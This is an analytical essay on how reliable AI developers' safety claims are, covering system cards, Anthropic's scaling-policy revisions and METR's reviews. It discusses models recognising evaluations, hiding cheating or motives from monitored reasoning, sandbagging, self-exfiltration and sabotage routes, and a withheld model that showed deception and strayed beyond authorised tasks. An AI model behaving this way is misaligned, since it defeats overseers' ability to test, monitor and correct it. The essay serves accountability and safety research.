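Anthropic did report some concerns. In the summary, it wrote that Mythos 5 fell short of the company's threshold for helping to create novel biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

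The strongest evidence came from an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, spent 16 hours designing a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. This looks much like a model replacing scarce expertise, which is what the threshold concerns. Anthropic still concluded that the model was too weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious errors to replace most world-class experts. Six teams are too few to settle the question, but a reader can follow Anthropic's reasoning and disagree with it.

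The card also disclosed a safeguard that many readers disliked. Fable 5 originally gave weaker help with requests about building the most advanced language models, and did not tell the user. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the day after the card was published. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic apologised a day later and promised to make the safeguard visible. Anthropic also revised the card.

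A hidden limit like this makes outside checking less reliable, because someone testing Fable 5 on such work could have measured a deliberately weakened model without knowing it. But critics knew about the limit only because Anthropic had described it in the card.

### Results that only the developer can correct

Readers could compare all those figures because Anthropic published them, but they couldn't reproduce many. Simula found that several of the strongest benchmark results depended on Anthropic's internal test software, private methods, very large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use. When Simula published its analysis, outsiders couldn't run the models at all, because Anthropic had shut them down worldwide to comply with a US export-control order.

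The card corrects earlier results from one of Anthropic's tests. For several generations, Anthropic had tested how much its models could speed up the training of a small language model. In 2026 it noticed that the test ran on whatever type of processor was free, which affected the measured speed. When it reran the test on a single type of processor, the measured speedup rose from 42 times to 61 times for Mythos Preview and from 22 to 36 for Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6's own card had also given the wrong number, 16.5 instead of 22.3.

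Most of the errors made the models look less capable at a task relevant to whether AI could speed up its own development. No outsider could have caught the processor problem from the published scores. To its credit, Anthropic found the mistake and published it, but readers had relied on the old scores until then.

A summary can also make outside testing sound more conclusive than it was. Anthropic wrote that testing by METR was consistent with its conclusion that Mythos 5 was well short of automating AI research. That is accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that METR had confirmed the conclusion. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. But it had run only 38 software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities from them. It also relied partly on information that Anthropic supplied, and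 said that a more confident judgement would need more time, tests and information.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview access to many of its internal Slack channels and asked whether the card's alignment section was a fair summary of what staff had found. The model wrote that it was, but added that Anthropic had expected some of the worse results as side effects of decisions to improve the model in other ways, and had not explained those decisions in the card. Anthropic commented that the review's tone was slightly warmer than its list of concerns seemed to merit. Mythos Preview could read discussions that no outsider sees, but it is Anthropic's product, so it can't replace an independent reviewer.

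### Whether other developers' claims are better supported

Unsupported claims are common in AI documentation generally. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale based on OECD principles. It found that 38.1% were well supported, 20.1% had no real support, and the rest fell in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsupported.

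These percentages should not be applied to Anthropic or OpenAI, because few of the documents studied resemble a 300-page system card. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish a model, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs standard tests on many developers' models. A poorly supported claim can also be true. The study is better evidence of a general pattern, that safety claims are harder to support than other claims, than of how any particular company performs.

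Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) made a closer comparison of three reports from leading developers, all from spring 2025. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, they checked how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported their chemical and biological tests. They used STREAM, a checklist of what a reader needs to know to interpret such a test. McCaslin also led the work on STREAM, so the checklist was partly their own, but they sent their ratings to the companies for comment before finishing.

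For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one of the three reports met the standard fully or partly, but no report met nearly that many on any single test. On their best-documented tests, OpenAI's report on its o3 model met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23 and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19. None of the reports gave a sample question, described in full how the testers drew out the model's best performance, or stated what result would have changed the company's conclusion. The last gap is the most serious for a statement of remaining risk, because the developer can then reach the same conclusion whatever the tests show.

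Two of their examples show how accurate numbers can mislead:

- OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories, which suggests no change. OpenAI had used an easier format, in which the model picks one right answer. When the test's makers asked both models to find every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The makers had recommended this format only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI was not dodging it.
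- Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models and found that reporting on less dramatic harms, in areas such as bias, privacy and environmental cost, was also sparse and often superficial. Reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. In interviews, developers said they gave this reporting low priority unless it helped sell the product or a regulation required it. Michael Riegler, who led the CAISS analysis, is a co-author, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

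### What the other companies publish

Developers divide their material differently, which makes their documents hard to compare. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) covers eight release documents from four companies. Google published a short model card for Gemini 3 Pro and put most of its argument in a separate safety report, so a reader of the card alone would learn that the model had reached none of Google's danger thresholds but not how Google had decided this. Meta's report on Muse Spark stated the risk before and after safeguards. Meta judged the model's chemical and biological abilities probably high-risk on their own, and the remaining risk acceptable with safeguards in place. This format is helpful because it shows readers how much depends on the safeguards working.

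Samadi's OpenAI examples are older. In its o1 card, OpenAI warned that its tests gave only a lower bound on risk, since better prompting or longer runs might bring out more ability. Simula found worsened safety results in OpenAI's more recent documents for GPT-5.5, comparable to those in Anthropic's card. It also judged that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI or Google did about how its models compared with rivals' and about contamination, where a model has seen test answers during training. But Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination that it used to give.

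Other developers have published much less at release. Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card and issued a short one the following month. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 with a technical report on training and benchmark scores, and added a safety evaluation when the journal *Nature* published the work in September.

Readers can't find errors in results that a company doesn't publish. They know about the fourteenfold rise in continued sabotage only because Anthropic let AISI run the test and then published the result. If critics punish Anthropic for such a figure and ignore rivals that haven't published theirs, they give every developer a reason to publish less. It would be fairer to ask the rivals for their figures.

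### A disclosure against interest

Developers sometimes publish findings that make them look bad. In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* reported a mistake in one training run. Google had meant to penalise the model for taking shortcuts, but accidentally penalised the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which developers read for signs of misbehaviour. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

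Google could have published only the first number, which would have looked like a safety improvement. By adding the second, it told readers that the fall did not mean the model took fewer shortcuts, and gave them a reason to distrust similar good news from any developer. The disclosure partly served Google's interest, since it illustrated why the company's policy is not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. It is still decent evidence that commercial pressure doesn't suppress every unwelcome result, though how many others stayed private is unknown.

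Anthropic had admitted to a related accident in the Mythos 5 card. Technical errors had exposed the model's reasoning to supervision in a small fraction of training episodes, as had happened with some earlier models. Anthropic mentioned this in one sentence of its update on alignment risk and did not estimate the effect. Google's figures show why a reader would want an estimate of that effect.

### When the model suspects a test

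Test awareness would be a problem even if a developer published everything. If a model behaves well because it thinks it is being tested, an accurate report of the results will still mislead readers.

AISI used new methods to make its test scenarios for Mythos 5 more realistic, and the model never mentioned that it might be in a test when it started a scenario from scratch. But when AISI showed it pairs of real and imitation work sessions and asked which was which, it chose correctly 84% of the time, compared with 72% for Mythos Preview and 50% for guessing. AISI concluded that it could not be confident that good behaviour in its tests would carry over to real use.

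Anthropic's best answer to this was to reduce the model's internal signals associated with suspecting a test and check whether it then behaved worse. Its behaviour didn't change dramatically, which is reassuring if the researchers had found the right signals. But Anthropic acknowledged that its measures of test awareness didn't agree with one another.

In Anthropic's own tests, recent Claude models have voiced such suspicions more often than older ones. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that when the institute tested a pre-release version of a later model, Mythos 5.2, in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. These tests may have differed from those AISI ran on Mythos 5, so the figure doesn't show how much awareness rose between the two models. It also doesn't prove that considering the possibility of a test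 changed the model's behavior.

Good behaviour in a test is much weaker evidence if the model suspected it was being tested. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 100 independent tests. Ordinarily, a reader could conclude with 95% confidence that it misbehaves less than about 3% of the time in similar situations. If the model suspected a test in 96 of them, only four runs show how it behaves without that suspicion, and four good runs rule out only a misbehaviour rate above about 53% with the same confidence. Even those four are doubtful, because Anthropic found that Mythos 5 sometimes suspected a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

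## Risk limits set in advance: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Reed and colleagues compared three developers' model reports and found that none stated what test result would have changed the company's conclusion. A developer that commits to a risk threshold in advance states this before it has the results. If a later model stays below the threshold, the developer's claim that the risk is acceptable deserves more trust, because the developer chose the standard before knowing which one would suit it.

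Whether a developer chooses its test before or after seeing the results matters even when nobody acts in bad faith. If a dangerous model has a 20% chance of looking safe on any one test, a developer that names its test in advance is falsely reassured 20% of the time. If it instead runs three independent tests and then decides which one counts, it can find a reassuring result 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). With ten tests, this rises to 89%. Real tests overlap, so the true gap would be smaller.

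A limit helps in this way only if it is measurable, if someone besides the developer can tell when a model crosses it, and if the developer has something to lose by changing it. A vague limit still lets the developer choose the test afterwards. If only the developer can check the limit, readers must rely on the same assurances they had reason to doubt. And a company that can rewrite its limit the week before a release is hardly bound by it.

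Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented attempt to set risk limits in advance. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023 and had reached the ninth by July 2026. The company keeps the old versions online, with dated reasons for each change.

### The promise to pause

The 2023 policy sorted models into numbered AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. If Anthropic's models advanced faster than its safeguards, the policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). In May 2025, the policy as written still allowed Anthropic to deploy or even store a model only if the model was well short of the danger thresholds or already had the required safeguards. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company had to reduce the risk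 to an acceptable level in the meantime.

Such policies were meant to get protections built, as well as to stop companies that lacked them. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a 2026 essay by someone who had worked with METR on the original idea, calls them "forcing functions" because a company that can't train its next model without certain protections has an urgent reason to build them. There is some evidence that this worked. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its level-3 safeguards, which include filters against requests for help with biological weapons, although it had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic might have built those filters anyway, but a published deadline probably helped the people who wanted them finished.

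The policy did less well as a fixed measure. After the first year Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and, in its public log of changes, Anthropic (2026) lists four shortfalls:

- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It changed its tests of autonomy without updating the policy.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.
- Tests in one area weren't designed to show the required safety margin, a sixfold buffer in the scale of training.

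Anthropic judged that none of these posed more than minimal risk, which seems right for a delay of three days. But in the second version of the policy, in October 2024, Anthropic dealt with two of the four by relaxing the rules. It doubled the interval between tests to six months and dropped the sixfold margin because it couldn't measure that margin confidently.

Anthropic also stopped specifying the tests in advance and would instead argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said that fixed tests might miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. These are real problems, but the change restored much of the discretion that thresholds are meant to remove, because the company could now choose its evidence after seeing it.

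### Changes shortly before releases

Anthropic revised the policy twice more in the weeks before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to get level-3 safeguards. It had once promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped that promise on 31 March 2025, about seven weeks before the release, saying that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels. It also promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

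On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the level-3 security standard, which covers theft of the model. The standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The revision also excluded all other sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote. It argued that the weapons danger at this level came from many people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal a model.

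The argument is reasonable, and an independent security expert might have accepted it. But Anthropic did not need any outsider to agree, and it made the argument just as the standard was about to apply for the first time, when a stricter reading could have delayed a product.

The timing of a revision is weak evidence on its own, though, because Anthropic releases models so often that almost any revision will fall shortly before a release. The direction of the change is better evidence, and so is whether the new wording altered a decision.

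### What version 3 removed

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy matched levels of capability with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable, and included a commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. According to Firstpost, the company also confirmed that it would no longer keep its commitment to pause or delay new models when development outpaced safety measures.

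In Version 3, Anthropic says it will carry out some measures, such as maintaining its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, whatever its rivals do. The other measures are recommendations for what the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's reason is that risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops and others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

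Competition was always the most obvious threat to a promise like this, and if the promise lapses when competition gets fierce, outsiders can't rely on it when they need it. Anthropic may still be right about what is best for the world, since pausing alone could achieve very little.

The new policy commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment covers a close race with one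 careless competitor, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for. In that situation, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

Anthropic probably didn't break the terms of its policy, because it had kept the power to amend them, but some people had heard a stronger commitment. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic wrote that Anthropic employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound them "to a mast", and that he should hold the company to it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now gave no weight to any developer's safety promises. That is a fair response to promises to stop, but it goes too far when applied to all safety promises, since Anthropic kept several that outsiders can check, including regular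 risk reports.

Anthropic now publishes a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", a list of dated goals, in place of the old commitments. One goal was to build an internal system that finds ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished on 6 October 2026. A goal with a date and a stated comparison is easier to measure than most of the old policy. But Anthropic grades itself on these goals, and missing the date would not have held back any model.

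### Two thresholds reworded in 2026

Section 1.3 of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists five changes to the policy since the previous report. Three concern the reports themselves. One lets a report describe Anthropic's position as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Another guarantees the full text, including the redacted parts, to fewer employees than before, when Anthropic promised it to all staff with regular clearance. The third changes governance and outside review, and allows several outside reviewers to split a report between them.

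The other two changes rewrote danger thresholds. The April wording below comes from version 3.1 of the policy and the July wording from version 3.4.

| What the threshold requires | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Novel weapons: the model's contribution | Significantly helps attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support | Replaces scarce expertise, so that a well-resourced team needn't recruit a world-leading specialist |
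| Novel weapons: possible harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Automated research: AI progress is twice as fast as | The rate expected without significant help from AI | That rate, and also the fastest sustained rate seen before AI helped significantly |
| Automated research: still faster progress | Could follow | Seems likely to follow |

Mowshowitz worried that the weapons threshold now covers only one route to disaster, the replacement of rare experts. He is right, but the required scale of harm is also lower, so a model could cross the new threshold by helping with a less destructive weapon.

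The new weapons wording took effect on 26 May 2026. The next month, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold but admitted that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which is close to the April wording. Whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the April threshold depends on whether it could have helped with weapons "far beyond" COVID-19, a question Anthropic no longer had to answer after changing the text. Crossing the threshold wouldn't have blocked the release. Anthropic's plan for a model that crosses it is to extend its existing protections to more kinds of request and to advise policymakers.

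The July wording made the research threshold harder to cross. If AI once improved by 10 points a year, and would now improve by only 5 without AI's help but still improves by 10 with it, the April wording would count that as a doubling, because 10 is twice 5. Under the July wording, progress would have to reach 20, twice the original 10. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect AI research speeding itself up, and steady progress isn't evidence of that. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

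This was at least the third formulation since February, and it took effect on 8 July, a week before the date the August report covers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, so the July change did not let it avoid the admission for long.

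Anthropic controls most of this process. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The public may first see a new version on the day it takes effect. An outside firm reviews compliance about once a year, but checks only whether Anthropic followed its procedures. The policy requires outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a model over the research threshold and has significant redactions, or when the trust asks for a review. Anthropic's officials normally decide whether a model is over that threshold.

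Mowshowitz no longer takes such limits literally "in either direction". If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find a way round it. If a model stays below the threshold but is obviously dangerous, he expects the company to act as though it had crossed. Anthropic's handling of Claude Opus 4.6 is evidence for the second prediction. In February 2026 the company decided that the model had not crossed an earlier research threshold, but said that it was getting harder to be sure and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It published a sabotage report for the model anyway. Mowshowitz would prefer companies to honour a threshold even when it seems silly, because people in a hurry to release a product are good at finding reasons why the threshold shouldn't count.

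### Calvin's criticism and Amodei's reply

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, published nine complaints about Anthropic's conduct, and Dario Amodei, its chief executive, answered them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the exchange. Calvin's complaints covered $500 billion of computing deals, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a draft federal bill that would have overridden parts of state law. He also objected to version 3 of the scaling policy, saying Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it couldn't give enough assurance about risk, and to a separate, weaker framework that Anthropic wrote for legal compliance.

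Amodei called the computing deals and research spending ordinary business, and agreed that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill and two other matters better. He defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility. He said Anthropic had lost a lot commercially by backing California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, building unusually strict filters against biological misuse, delaying its Mythos model, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. More broadly, Amodei argues that a safety-minded developer can raise standards across the industry, and can do this far more effectively if it is one of the leading developers.

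Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were costly, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. The choices are decent evidence about Anthropic's motives, because a company that cared only about revenue would probably have made fewer of them. That is a reason to trust Anthropic's risk statements somewhat more.

But they don't answer Calvin's complaint about the policy. Anthropic chose each sacrifice as it came up, and knew roughly what it would cost. Under the old policy, outsiders could know in advance what would make the company stop, even when stopping would be very expensive. Someone who believes everything Amodei wrote still can't say what finding would make Anthropic stop training its next model while a careless rival is close behind. Flexibility is valuable when rules turn out to be wrong, as some of the 2023 rules did. The company could have kept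 some flexibility and still made changes harder, for example by giving the public 90 days' notice before relaxing a threshold, or by letting an outside body veto the change.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat their rivals

OpenAI has had a Preparedness Framework since 2023 and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework since 2024. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) points out that these two companies and Anthropic all write their own thresholds, run the tests, grade their own compliance and can revise the rules whenever they like.

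In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks in the world have changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also says it will keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

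Critics said the clause allows OpenAI to weaken its requirements, but in one respect it commits OpenAI to more than version 3 commits Anthropic. OpenAI's requirements stand until a rival releases a high-risk system, and outsiders can see a release. Anthropic's commitments to delay apply only once it has strong evidence about its competitors, which it admits it often won't have. However, OpenAI itself makes every judgement the clause requires, including whether the rival's system is high-risk.

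Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. In the February 2025 version of its policy, it described its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. All three companies have therefore linked their limits in some way to what their competitors do.

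Each company can defend its own clause, but together the clauses could lower standards without anyone deciding to do so. If one developer relaxes a safeguard, a second may cite that as a reason to relax its own, and the first can then cite the second. OpenAI's duty to announce an adjustment would at least make the decline visible.

### How outsiders score the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the people who make those decisions. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

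Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. This result most undermines statements of remaining risk, because a developer that never says what level of risk is acceptable can't be wrong when it calls the remaining risk acceptable. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development, and that it was often unclear who had the final say.

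The low totals partly reflect a demanding standard. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that also developed the risk-management model behind the criteria, and they acknowledge that AI developers are new to this while the other industries have had decades of practice. They scored whether a commitment appeared in the text, so the scores don't measure how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it. Their most useful comparison is with what companies already do. A company that adopted the best practices already in use among the 12 would score 54%, three times the median, so the low scores aren't only the result of an unattainable standard.

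The study predates version 3, so Anthropic's 34% applies to a policy that still contained the promise to pause. Stelling and colleagues had already found that some companies' commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. They also say that outsiders need change logs to tell a sensible revision from a retreat, and Anthropic does better than most companies at providing them.

A later review reached a similar conclusion about the industry. In July 2026 Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that leading developers had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. The review was probably the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, published the same week by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. According to Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026),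 seven outside experts graded nine companies for the index. They put Anthropic first in five of six areas, but found that companies had reversed earlier red lines, including bans on military work, and did badly on preparing for existential risks. The reversals are firmer evidence than the grades, which depend heavily on the experts' own views, because a reader can compare the old and new policies.

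### The model OpenAI held back

Companies with weak published limits may still withhold a model. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

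OpenAI gave up a planned flagship release even though its rivals ship new models every few months, which shows that commercial plans do not always prevail.

However, the decision looks like a private judgement rather than the application of a published limit. OpenAI's April 2025 framework had thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI listed the undermining of safeguards only as a subject for research, without a threshold. Jain referred to the company's standards, but OpenAI had not told the public in advance how much deception it would accept.

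OpenAI's private standard was evidently strict enough to stop a release. But outsiders couldn't have predicted that decision, and if OpenAI had released the model anyway, they wouldn't have known that it had failed the standard. They also can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra passed because it behaved better or because OpenAI relaxed the standard. OpenAI could settle that by publishing the standard and both models' results against it.

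## Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, October 2025 to October 2026

Between October 2025 and October 2026, Anthropic let METR, an outside organization, review its arguments about catastrophic risk four times and see evidence it had not published. METR agreed each time that the risk was low or very low. It found the first argument mostly sound, but the third inadequate and the fourth "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

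METR critiqued Anthropic's argument and did not estimate the risk from scratch, though it sometimes added evidence from its own tests of the models.

### One corrected answer and many unchecked ones

Anthropic wrote its first report of this kind, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, as practice for duties it might later have under its scaling policy. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk of sabotage "very low, but not fully negligible". Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. The report examines nine ways this could happen, such as a model quietly underperforming on safety research, hiding flaws in code for a future model to exploit, or copying itself to outside computers. Bowman and colleagues supported their conclusion with three general claims: Opus 4 made too many errors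 on long tasks, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex ones, and it was unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals.

METR began its official review on 20 August 2025, two months before publication. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal team, samples of data from its tests, and the internal evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below its next threshold for autonomy. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability, and that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception in its reasoning.

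The checklist led to the review's most useful discovery. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to misbehave without mentioning it, as Google's accident with Gemini 4 Argon suggests. Nobody at Anthropic had noticed a problem with the answer until METR asked for details. Anthropic then looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

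METR had no way to test most of the other answers like this. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to see whether their accounts matched. Anthropic agreed and asked for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's. One interview is a weak check. If one employee in ten knew that an answer was false and would say so, one interview would have a 10% chance of exposing it, and ten would have a 65% chance. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. When it published the review, METR admitted that it had taken many answers on trust, and that a developer trying to game the process could have succeeded.

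METR objected mainly to Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 couldn't hide a bad motive because it was poor at complex deception. METR replied that keeping quiet about a motive may not be complex. If training rewarded the model for not mentioning certain thoughts, the model could act on them by something like instinct, without ever planning to hide them. METR also doubted one of Anthropic's reassurances about reward hacking, in which a model cheats to earn a good score. During training, the cheating that Anthropic caught and the mentions of cheating in the model's reasoning had fallen at the same rate. Anthropic thought a model learning to hide its cheating would have stopped mentioning it sooner, but METR saw no clear reason to expect that.

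METR still considered hidden misalignment of this kind unlikely in Opus 4, because of the model's limited abilities and experience with its predecessors. It listed three significant issues and nine minor ones in the final text, down from six and 17 in an earlier draft, after Anthropic fixed many of the problems. METR judged the evidence strong enough overall to support the conclusion. Like Anthropic, it blurred two grades of risk, agreeing in its summary that the risk was "low" and in the body that it was "very low".

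### Five redacted passages, and answers that stayed private

In February 2026 Anthropic published its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 with five passages removed, all of which METR read. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic labelled four of them as intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety. METR found these labels slightly inaccurate. One of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and the safety passage also concerned Anthropic's operational security. METR thought that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic and taught the public little more about the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside.

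These findings are unremarkable, which is reassuring because readers of the public version could not check for themselves. At least for the first report, in 2025, Anthropic had made the redacted text available to its technical staff as well as to METR.

A redaction mark shows only where Anthropic removed something that it had written into the report. METR also asked more than two dozen questions about Opus 4.6, and Anthropic gave it information in reply that does not appear in the report. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out, and some of it mattered:

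- Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was so similar to Opus 4.5 that it was very unlikely to have acquired dangerous goals. Partly because of what Anthropic told it privately about changes in scale and training, METR concluded that the older model's behaviour gave no strong assurance about the newer one.
- Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It told METR that the experiment had flaws and that the model probably did worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had mistakes nobody had caught.
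- Anthropic had used a model to scan its training tasks for any that rewarded seeking power. The scan failed to run on 4% of them. Anthropic did a basic human check of those tasks, which satisfied METR for the most part.

METR had two major objections to the argument. It thought the tests of Opus 4.6's behaviour were weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed, because the model might have recognised them as tests and because they had missed some minor misbehaviour. It also found very little evidence in the report for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. The main evidence was a small survey of Anthropic employees.

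Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR marked its view of this claim as "Uncertain". This doubt is serious because a clean test result means little if the model could have faked it. METR still agreed that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

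### A survey that could not show low risk

Another of Anthropic's arguments from that month depended even more on surveying employees. In its first full risk report, the company argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its models had reached the top of most of its autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

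METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found several faults in the survey. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", which the form defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen people who all put the chance at 45% would have given the same answers as sixteen who put it at 1%. The question also appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in that period, which could have nudged people toward a low answer.

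Five of the 16 gave a more worrying answer anyway. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Because Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk, the follow-up could make the survey more reassuring but not less. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had only summaries of the conversations.

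Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR said Anthropic had miscounted a missing response as a negative one. One answer in 16 hardly changes the estimate, but the mistake made the survey look unanimous when an answer was missing, and no reader of the public report could have spotted it. METR learned of it through correspondence with Anthropic. Anthropic was expected to correct the text, so METR wrote one review of the original report and another of the anticipated revision, and recommended that readers use the first, which keeps the error on the record.

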